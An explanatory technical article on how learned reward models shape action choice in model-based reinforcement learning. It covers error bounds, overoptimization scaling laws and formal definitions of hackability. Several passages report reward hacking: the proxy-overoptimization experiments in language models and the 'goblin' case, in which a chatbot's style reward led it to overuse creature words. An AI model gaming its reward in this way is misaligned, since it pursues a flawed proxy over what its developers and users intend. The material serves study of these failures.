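# Learned reward models in model-based deep reinforcement learning: how predicted reward decides which simulated action is taken

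## Choosing an action by simulating it and predicting its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks of many layers. In model-based deep reinforcement learning, a learned model predicts how the surroundings respond to an action, so the program can simulate an action before taking it or learn from simulated attempts. Each simulated step also needs a reward, which many systems predict with a second learned model. The program's choice of action then depends on both predictions.

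Simulating actions is useful because learning from real experience alone can take too many trials. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of Rainbow, a method that plays Atari video games without any model of them. It needs millions of frames, equal to many days of play at normal speed, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. On a physical robot, that many trials would be slow and would break things.

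### The loop and its parts

The agent is the program, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, uses it to form a description of the situation (the state), and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The reward function is the task's true rule for assigning a number to each state and action. In a maze, for example, it might give 1 for stepping onto the exit and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule or network that maps a state to an action.

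A good agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a sequence of steps, with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A value function is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a state.

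Simulation adds two more predictors, both of which take a state and an action as input. The dynamics model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward, which lets the agent use it in place of the reward function. Because raw images are hard to predict, many agents first compress each observation into a latent state, a short learned vector that represents it. The dynamics model and any component that compresses observations together make up the world model.

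*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward model as separate from the world model, although many authors count it as part of the world model. The paper does so with good reason, because the reward model needs its own data and is a separate source of error. An agent can predict the outcome of an action perfectly and still be quite wrong about its reward.

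An imagined rollout is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that the learned models produce when they run forward without interacting with the environment. A counterfactual action is one that the agent simulates to compare with others, whether or not the agent then takes it.

### The decision rule

Suppose the agent looks H steps ahead. It starts from the current state s₀ and considers a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, and so on up to the last one before step H. Writing r̂ for the reward model, V̂ for the value function and ŝ for an imagined state, the score of the sequence is

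score = r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(ŝ₁, a₁) + γ² r̂(ŝ₂, a₂) + … + γ^H V̂(ŝ_H)

and the agent prefers the sequence with the highest score. In words: add up γ^t times the predicted reward at each imagined step t, then add γ^H times the predicted value of the last imagined state. That last term covers everything beyond the horizon. Where the environment is partly random, the score is an average over several rollouts of the same actions. *Value Summation* (2022), a paper on scoring functions for such agents, states the rule in this form but calls the final term a terminal reward. Murphy puts a value function there and leaves out its discount.

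The reward model predicts the reward for the first action in the current state, and the dynamics model predicts the next state. The reward model then predicts the reward for the second action in that predicted state, and the process repeats up to the horizon. The sum doesn't include the true reward function, so true rewards can influence the choice only through the data used to train r̂ and V̂.

### Three ways in which imagined actions affect real ones

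An agent can apply the rule directly when it acts by using a planner, a procedure that compares imagined rollouts and picks the first action of the best one. The agent takes that action, observes the result, discards the rest of the plan and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Planners can rarely check every sequence. Four possible actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences, so planners sample instead. The simplest method draws random action sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method, which Murphy also describes, draws sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the top few, refits the distribution to those and repeats. Each round moves the candidates toward sequences with higher predicted reward. A planner that scores 500 five-step sequences makes 2,500 reward predictions for one real action.

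Simulating actions before choosing one makes planning slow, but it lets designers train the world model on data without rewards and swap in a new reward model later. The agent's behaviour then changes at the next step.

A planner can also choose the wrong action when all its predictions are correct. In a small example from Murphy, going up from the start leads with equal chance to one of two states. Each state gives a reward of 30 for the right second move and nothing for the wrong one, and the right move differs between the two. Going down gives a certain reward of 20. A planner that has to fix both moves in advance values going up at 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for observing the state before the second move values going up at 30, which is 10 more than the first planner gets.

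The second way is to simulate during training instead of when the agent acts. The agent generates imagined rollouts in the background, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts a policy network to make actions with high predicted returns more likely. Timor and colleagues call this training in imagination when the policy update involves no contact with the environment. Dreamer, a series of agents treated below, is the best-known example. The agent uses the reward model only during training; when it acts, the policy network alone chooses the action from the state. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) notes that a decision-time planner usually discards its local estimates once the agent has chosen an action, whereas background planning happens well before the agent has to act in any given state. So if someone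 corrects the reward model, a decision-time planner chooses better actions immediately, but a policy network still reflects the old predictions until it has trained on new ones.

In tree search, the agent builds a tree of possible continuations from the current state, one branch at a time. It picks an action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, predicts the next state and the reward, and estimates the value of the new state. It then uses the predicted reward and value to revise its estimates for the earlier actions. After many such passes, the better actions have the most visits. The agent uses the visit counts to choose its move and trains a policy network to reproduce them, which helps later searches choose better actions to explore. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searched using the known rules of the game, while its successor MuZero also learned the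 dynamics and the rewards.

Authors classify MuZero differently because its reward predictions affect its actions in two ways. The agent uses the reward model in every search before a real move, and the predictions also shape the policy, which learns from the search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero among agents that plan when they act, while Timor and colleagues group it with methods that train in imagination. Each classification describes one of the two effects.

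### Dyna

Richard Sutton introduced the idea in 1990 under the name Dyna. The abstract of *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* describes a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. Dyna plans in the background, and *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) specifies that no planning takes place between perception and action.

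At each step, the agent starts with a state and an action and gets the next state and a reward from either the world or the model. It compares the reward plus the discounted value of the next state with the value it had expected. The agent becomes more likely to take that action if the result is better than expected and less likely if it is worse. The update is the same for real and simulated experience, so a predicted reward affects the agent's choices as much as a real reward of the same size.

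In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested learning from simulated steps in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. He gave the agent 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for every real one and averaged 100 runs of each. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it learned only one more step of the route on each early trip, working back from the goal.

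The reward models in these early systems were very simple. In the tabular version of Dyna that Murphy gives, the model is a table of the last reward the agent saw for each state and action. For actions that the agent had never tried, one variant, Dyna-Q, assumed a reward of zero and no change of state. In a maze where nearly every step earns zero, the reward guess is almost always right, but it is wrong for the step that earns a reward. Sutton's remedy was a bonus that grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action. When he opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps, only the agent with the bonus found it, though its detours had slightly reduced its reward before then.

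### Where the reward model's training data come from

In Sutton's maze the environment supplies the reward, as a video game does when it displays a score. Every real step therefore yields a labelled example of state, action and reward, with no separate labelling needed. The reward model learns from these examples by ordinary regression, minimizing the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. The agent can check any prediction by taking the action.

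For many tasks nobody can write down such a signal. For example, no sensor can measure whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly. People then have to mark behaviour as good or bad, or say which of two attempts they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Timor and colleagues give preference labels and expert evaluation in robotics as examples, and note that such data typically cost more than data about dynamics. An agent can log thousands of state transitions while a person watches one clip. So the reward model may have far fewer examples than the dynamics model, and those examples cover only the behaviour that someone chose to show the judges.

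Some projects look for a cheaper substitute. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a reward model for the game Minecraft that was trained on a large collection of videos paired with text. It takes the last several frames and a goal in words, such as shearing a sheep for wool, and scores how well they match. It needs several frames because a single image seldom shows whether the agent has achieved the goal.

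The designers may choose the emitted reward signal badly, in which case the agent can collect a lot of reward through behaviour they never wanted. Behaviour that scores well on the reward the agent optimises but badly on the intended reward is called reward hacking. A more accurate reward model does not fix this problem, because it would only predict the badly chosen signal more accurately.

### One choice, several errors

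Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 compares two plans of three steps each, after which the task ends. Plan A has true rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Plan B has true rewards of 2, 2 and 2, for a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. A is the right choice, and an agent that follows B gets a return 2.68 lower.

Either of two errors in the reward model can lead to choosing plan B. If the model fails to predict the reward of 10, plan A scores zero. This is a missed reward, one that occurs in the environment but not in the predictions. If the model instead predicts 6 for B's last step, whose true reward is 2, then B scores 2 + 1.8 + 4.86 = 8.66 and beats A. This is a false high reward, a high prediction for a state or action whose true reward is low. The table also lists two errors that occur outside the reward model.

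| What goes wrong | Score of A | Score of B | Agent picks | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 5.42 | A | 8.1 |
| Reward model predicts 0 instead of 10 at A's last step | 0 | 5.42 | B | 5.42 |
| Reward model predicts 6 instead of 2 at B's last step | 8.1 | 8.66 | B | 5.42 |
| Dynamics model ends A in the wrong state, one with a true reward of 0 | 0 | 5.42 | B | 5.42 |
| Agent simulates two steps only, and the value function puts what remains of A at 6 instead of 10 | 4.86 | 5.42 | B | 5.42 |

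The four failures look the same from the outside. In the fourth row, the reward model gives the correct reward for the state it receives, but that state is wrong, so better transition data would help and more reward labels would not. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) formally separates the reward model's own error from the error it inherits from imagined states. The inherited error can grow along a rollout even when the reward model is accurate at every step. A dynamics error can also make a plan look better than it is, by predicting that the plan leads to a good state it will never reach. Behaviour that scores well only because the dynamics model is wrong is called model exploitation. The failure in the last row calls instead for a better value function or a longer lookahead.

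Whether an error in predicted reward changes the agent's choice depends on where the error falls as well as its size. If the reward model adds 1 to every prediction, both plans gain 2.71 and the agent still picks A. An error confined to one step of one plan can reverse the choice if it exceeds about 3.31 on the last step, or 2.68 on the first step, where no discount applies. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested a similar claim about predicted states, that models with similar total error can support different decisions depending on where the error falls. It used 55 models of a small grid world, all with the same planner.

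The two reward errors also differ in whether the agent gets evidence of them. An agent that follows B because of the false 6 receives 2 at the last step, which gives it a new example that contradicts the prediction, provided the environment emits a reward or someone is there to judge. An agent that missed the 10 follows B, predicts 2, 2 and 2, and receives exactly that. It gets no evidence of its error unless something like Sutton's bonus makes it try plan A for another reason.

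## How much damage an error in predicted reward can do

An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward can tolerate a good deal of error, because a wrong prediction matters only when it changes which plan comes first.

A plan's error is its predicted score minus its true return. The agent picks plan B over a truly better plan A only if B's error exceeds A's by more than the gap between their true returns. In the last section's example, where the gap was 2.68, a single error in B's third reward had to exceed about 3.3 for the agent to pick B. Much smaller errors can have the same effect if they are spread over many steps. If the reward model predicts 0.5 too little at each of A's steps and 0.5 too much at each of B's, A scores 6.745 and B scores 6.775, so the agent picks B.

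The same condition limits how much return the agent can lose by choosing the wrong plan. When two plans have nearly equal returns, a tiny error can make the agent choose the worse one, but it loses almost no return. For the agent to lose 100 units, the errors in the two plans' predicted returns must differ by more than 100 units.

### The worst case when the dynamics are exact

Suppose that the dynamics model makes no mistakes, that every reward prediction is within e of the truth, and that the agent finds the policy with the highest predicted return. In a task that never ends, the errors in one policy's score add up to at most

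e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

The truly best policy's score is too low by at most e/(1 − γ), and the chosen policy's score is too high by at most the same amount. Since the chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one, its true return falls short of the best by at most 2e/(1 − γ).

The loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e at γ = 0.9 and 200e at γ = 0.99. The largest possible return grows at the same rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2e of that maximum. For e = 0.05, that is a tenth.

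Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. If one policy earns 2e more than another at every step, a reward model that underrates the better policy by e and overrates the other by e scores them equally, so the agent may choose the worse one.

The weak point is e, the largest error over every state and action that the search can reach. Ordinary training minimizes the average squared error on the examples in the data, so a reward model can be off by 0.01 on average and by 5 in a region with no labeled examples. If the model overestimates reward in that region, a search for high scores will tend to find it.

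### Errors that change no choice

Some large errors do no harm. If the reward model triples every reward, every return triples and the order of the plans stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step was also harmless for the two three-step plans, but it can change the choice when the agent can end the task. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and the model adds 1 at every step, wandering forever has a predicted return of 10 at γ = 0.9. Leaving at once has a predicted return of 2, so the agent never leaves.

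Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent earns extra for reaching states of high potential and pays it back on leaving them. Over H steps, with discounting, the terms in the middle cancel:

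(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All plans start from the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the other term approaches zero as H grows. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount. A reward model can therefore lead the agent to the best policy even if it is far from the true reward function at every step, so prediction error alone is not enough reason to reject it.

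The cancellation is less complete when the planning horizon is short, because the residual term γ^H Φ(s_H) depends on where a plan stops and is only lightly discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner looks two steps ahead. One plan earns true rewards of 1 and 1 and stops in a state with zero potential, so it scores 1.9. Another earns no true reward but stops in a state with a potential of 5, so it scores 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and the planner chooses it. With a fifty-step horizon, the same potential would add less than 0.03 to the score.

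A value function at the end of the rollout can remove the residual at any horizon. If the agent learned its values from the same shaped rewards, each state's value is lower by exactly that state's potential, which cancels the residual. The residual returns if someone replaces the reward model but keeps the old value function.

### Reward error beside dynamics error

In practice both models are wrong. Timor and colleagues bound the combined effect on any one policy. Let ε_rew be the largest error of the reward model and ε_dyn the largest one-step error of the dynamics model. The policy's true return and its imagined return then differ by at most

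ε_rew/(1 − γ) + C ε_dyn, where C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants. They give the most that the next state, the reward and the policy's action, respectively, can change when the input changes by one unit.

At each step, the proof compares the true reward in the true state with the predicted reward in the imagined state. It separates this difference into two parts. The first is the difference between the predicted and true rewards in the imagined state, which is the reward model's own error and never exceeds ε_rew. The second is the difference between the true rewards in the imagined and true states. This second part can grow, because each step may multiply the distance between the two states by L_f(1 + L_π) and then add a new error of up to ε_dyn.

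The reward term is the e/(1 − γ) derived above, and a choice between two policies doubles it for the same reason as before. The dynamics term can be far larger. For example, if γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and the policy takes the same action everywhere, so that L_π = 0, the coefficient of reward error is 10. The coefficient of dynamics error is about 16 if L_f = 0.5 and 90 if L_f = 1. The bound no longer applies once γL_f(1 + L_π) reaches 1. The reward error ε_rew also covers imagined states that could never occur in the environment. Erik Talvitie's bound, in the next section, addresses this problem.

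Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 small problems, of which 150 were synthetic and 375 were a standard type from control theory, with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 29 times larger than the actual gap on the control problems and about 286 times larger on the synthetic ones. It is therefore a poor forecast of the typical gap, although in the worst case on each benchmark the gap came within about 0.1% of the bound.

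They also found that the reward error shrank faster with more data than the dynamics error in one synthetic environment, whose true dynamics and rewards were small random neural networks. The reward error fell in proportion to N^−0.96 and the dynamics error in proportion to N^−0.11, where N is the number of samples. Ten times as much data therefore cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by about 22%.

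The experiment doesn't show that rewards are the easy part to learn in general. It helped that a reward is one number and a next state is many, but the reward model also had the same architecture as the network that produced the true rewards, and no human judge had to label anything. On the control problems, both exponents were close to 1. The fits also describe average squared error on held-out data, whereas the bound depends on the largest error.

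Timor and colleagues use the bound and such exponents to derive a formula for splitting a budget between dynamics samples and reward samples. The formula favours buying more reward labels when they are cheaper or when γ is smaller, because a smaller γ gives dynamics errors fewer steps in which to build up. It is more reliable for deciding which way to shift the budget than by how much. With Lipschitz constants that hold over the whole domain, it overstated the best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples by a median factor of almost 2,000 on the control problems.

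### Noise averages out and bias doesn't

The size of an error matters less for training a policy if the error changes sign from one observation to the next. Timor and colleagues study this for REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. If each observed reward is the true reward plus independent, zero-mean noise, the average policy update is the same as it would be without the noise. The noise only adds variance to individual updates, and the upper bound on this added variance falls as 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts.

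Under the bound, many cheap, noisy labels are better than a few careful ones if the noise variance falls more slowly than the price of a label rises. Careful labels are better if the variance falls faster than the price rises. The cheapest labels are also best if some noise remains at any price.

A systematic error, by contrast, biases the policy update. If the predicted reward is too high by an amount b(s, a) that depends on the state and action, the average update equals the correct one plus a term that pushes the policy toward collecting more b. Using more rollouts reduces the variance of the update but doesn't remove this term. The term is zero only if every nearby policy collects the same total b, as happens when b is constant and rollouts have a fixed length.

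A trained reward model's errors mostly belong in this category. If the agent queries the model twice with the same state and action, it gets the same wrong number both times. The result on noise applies to a person who scores each rollout afresh and sometimes scores too high, sometimes too low. It gives little reassurance about a fixed network that an agent queries millions of times, even if the network's errors average to zero over all states.

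### Searching overrates the winner

Even when errors in predicted reward average zero across all plans, the agent tends to overestimate the reward of the plan it chooses, because an overestimate makes it more likely to choose that plan. This effect grows with the number of plans the agent compares.

Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian. On average, the agent overrates the highest-scoring plan by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error when it compares 10 plans, 2.5 when it compares 100, and 3.2 when it compares 1,000.

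In this example the agent loses nothing, because all the plans are equally good. But if we add a familiar plan that is truly better by two standard deviations, and the reward model predicts its reward perfectly, at least one of the original 100 will outscore it about nine times in ten. The agent will then choose a worse plan.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for plans that differ in quality. Let X be a plan's true value and Z an independent error with a mean of zero, both Gaussian. If a plan's score lies some distance above the average, the expected true value lies above the average by only

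Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

times that distance. With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is real. The best of 100 plans then has an expected score 3.5 standard deviations of X above the average and an expected true value about 1.8 above it. With 1,000 plans the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The agent is more and more overoptimistic, but a wider search still finds it better plans.

So independent Gaussian errors of this kind can't explain an agent that does worse the more it searches. That requires errors that are larger in some regions than in others, and a search that moves into the regions with larger errors. The cross-entropy method from the last section can move this way, since each round draws new plans near the previous round's highest-scoring ones. Some offline methods counter this drift by penalizing uncertainty, as a later section describes. Errors that plans share cancel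 when the plans are compared, so if the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overrating among equally good plans falls by half.

### A measurement in language models

The experiment that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022 remains a standard reference on how far one can optimize a learned reward before the true reward falls. It used language models of the GPT-3 generation. A language model writes a response and the reward model scores the finished text. This setting has no dynamics model, so every failure comes from the reward model.

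Measuring the damage with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and defined its score, which they call the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold reward in each pair. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

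One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. A planner that draws random action sequences and keeps the best works in the same way. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

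- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. In both, the gold score first rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where this e is the base of natural logarithms. To take made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25 put the best-of-n peak at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. By d = 4 the whole gain would be gone.

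Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on 60,000, and the results supported its prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they remained more reliable under optimization. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Penalizing the distance only stopped the optimization earlier and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

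They attribute α partly to the selection effect and β mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the two causes. If it is right, collecting new labels on the responses that the optimized model now produces should help. If the same total distance d is split equally across k rounds, each with fresh labels, and α and β stay constant, the formula predicts a gain of βd log k over a single round.

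The gold reward is also the main limitation, because it is a network of the same family as the proxies and its errors may resemble theirs. The setup also leaves out any difference between what human judges mark as better and what they want.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely repeat. Long free-form answers probably meet that condition. The correction moves the points only along the horizontal axis and leaves the gold scores unchanged.

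*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the curve and its peak must depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and considers how far to optimize for a given number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 configurations and calls the result descriptive rather than a law, partly because the learned evaluator that measured the outcome had also selected the checkpoints.

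### Goblins

A recent case from a deployed product shows how small the error can be. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase continued with later models. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

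OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff audited, this reward was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem that did not. OpenAI uses only the term "reward signal", while Rogero (2026) calls it a reward model in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The case involved no world model or simulated action, and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

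The error was a bias. A slight preference for one word does no visible harm in a single answer, but this one was in the same direction across most of the data, so more training strengthened the habit.

Although OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, creature words increased in nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's staff had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool.

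### When two reward functions rank policies oppositely

The bounds so far limit how much an agent can lose. A stricter standard would be that raising the predicted return never lowers the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when that is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal.

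Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a reward for each room.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Opposite rankings? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The proxy puts the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The proxy puts the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

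The proxy in the top row gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but it is still safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

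Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any policy that acts with some randomness, two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. A policy's return is the sum of each reward times the discounted number of times the policy collects it, so the return is linear in these counts. The counts that random policies can produce fill a continuous region. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step within that region raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those sets also contain such regions.

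The outcome is better with a finite list of policies, because every true reward function then has a different, non-trivial proxy that never reverses its ranking of any two policies. If the true reward function changes gradually until two policies swap places, they must tie just before the swap, and the reward function at that tie has not yet reversed any pair. A planner that scores 500 fixed action sequences is closer to this situation. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that training will find it.

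These results are consistent with the bound of 2e/(1 − γ). If every predicted reward is within e of the true reward, the model can reverse the ranking of two policies only when their true returns differ by less than that bound. Almost any imperfect reward model therefore reverses some pair, but an accurate one reverses only pairs whose true returns are close. The theorem does not give the size of the loss or how often a learning agent will encounter a reversed pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition even counts policies with a low predicted and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to find by optimizing the prediction. As an example, they say an agent would be very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

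*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a designer fears. It applies to a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the ordinal question to dynamics models, with the reward function now assumed correct. Returns are not linear in the dynamics, so the earlier proof fails. The new proof instead compares how small policy changes affect the return under each model. If some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, then the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, the models rank all policies alike.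 The conclusion matches the one for rewards: over the set of all policies that act with some randomness, any two dynamics models that rank policies differently reverse some pair, provided neither model gives every policy the same return.

For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward function don't guarantee a safe imperfect dynamics model. The paper also corrects the result of Skalse and colleagues for finite lists, which needs the additional assumption that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Both papers assume finitely many states and actions, so their results don't cover robots with continuous joint angles.

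*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* goes on to bound the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for a next state, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any outcome. Call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. No pair of policies can then show a gap above ε in opposite directions under the two models as long as the effective horizon is at most

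[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 steps. Reaching 101 steps requires δ to be a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001.

The bound for reward errors grows more slowly with the effective horizon than the bound for dynamics errors. By the same two-sided measure, reward predictions within e of the truth can reverse gaps of at most e/(1 − γ), which is 10e at an effective horizon of 10 and 100e at 100. The paper's simplified bound for dynamics errors gives 100δ and 10,000δ at the same horizons. A wrong reward counts only at the step where it occurs, whereas a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for all the steps that follow. These figures are upper bounds, and a particular model with the same error may reverse only much smaller gaps.

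## Shooter and VizDoom: rewards predicted for states that cannot occur

The bounds in the last section depend on the reward model's error in every state the agent might imagine. Some imagined states can never occur in the environment, so nobody can observe the correct reward for them. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in a small video game called Shooter.

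### An image the real game never shows

In Shooter, a spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upward at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point. Hitting a target's bullseye earns 20 points, and hitting it elsewhere earns 10. The target then explodes, and the explosion shows how much the hit was worth, so a reward model can learn to predict reward from explosions.

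The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image separately, using a block of pixels around that position in the current image. The block is seven pixels wide and five high, so it extends only two rows below the center. When a bullet arrives under a target, it lies outside the block for some of the pixels that are about to change. The model predicts those pixels incorrectly, and the next imagined image contains a misshapen explosion that never occurs in the real game.

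Recordings of the real game contain no such image, so they can't show what reward to predict for it. The true reward function doesn't determine this either, since it could assign −5, 0 or 20 to the misshapen explosion and still be correct in every state that can occur. The useful prediction for planning is 20, because the imagined bullet has just hit a bullseye. But this holds only for this dynamics model, since a model with a different flaw might produce the same image after a miss.

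More data wouldn't fix the dynamics model, because the missing information isn't in its input. Talvitie calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the environment, and considers misspecification inevitable in any problem of real interest.

### Comparing rewards at parallel steps

Talvitie analyses a simple planner. For each possible first action, it generates many imagined rollouts that continue with random actions, and averages their predicted returns. It then takes the action with the highest average. The planner chooses well if these averages are close to the average returns the same actions would produce in the real game.

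Suppose the real game and the dynamics model start from the same state and run in parallel with the same actions. At step t the game is in state s_t and the model is in state z_t, which may differ. Talvitie's Theorem 5 states that the average gap between the real and the imagined return over T steps is at most

Σ γ^(t−1) · E| r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(z_t, a_t) |, summed over t = 1, …, T

where r is the reward function, r̂ is the reward model and E denotes an average over starting states and rollouts. At each step, the formula compares the reward the game really pays with the reward the model predicts for its own imagined state. Talvitie calls the sum the hallucinated reward error. No term measures whether the imagined states are correct.

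The more common approach, which Timor and colleagues also follow, adds a reward error to a dynamics error. In Talvitie's setting, the bound of this kind is

Σ γ^(t−1) · E| r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(s_t, a_t) | + 2M Σ γ^t · P(wrong next state)

where M is the largest possible reward and the second sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The reward model's error now counts only in real states. Every wrong imagined state counts as if it caused the largest possible error in reward, even when the predicted reward is right.

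With γ = 0.9 and M = 20, and ignoring the penalty for shooting, if a bullet hits a bullseye at the fourth step and the model renders the explosion incorrectly, the second formula adds 2 × 20 × 0.9³, or about 29, for that step. The hallucinated reward error adds 0.9³ × |20 − r̂|, where r̂ is the reward predicted for the misshapen explosion. This is zero if r̂ is 20 and about 15 if r̂ is 0.

The hallucinated reward error never exceeds the separated bound (Theorem 6). In the proof, steps where the imagined state matches the real one add the same reward error to both. Steps where the states differ add the actual difference in reward, which is at most M, to the hallucinated error and at least M to the separated bound.

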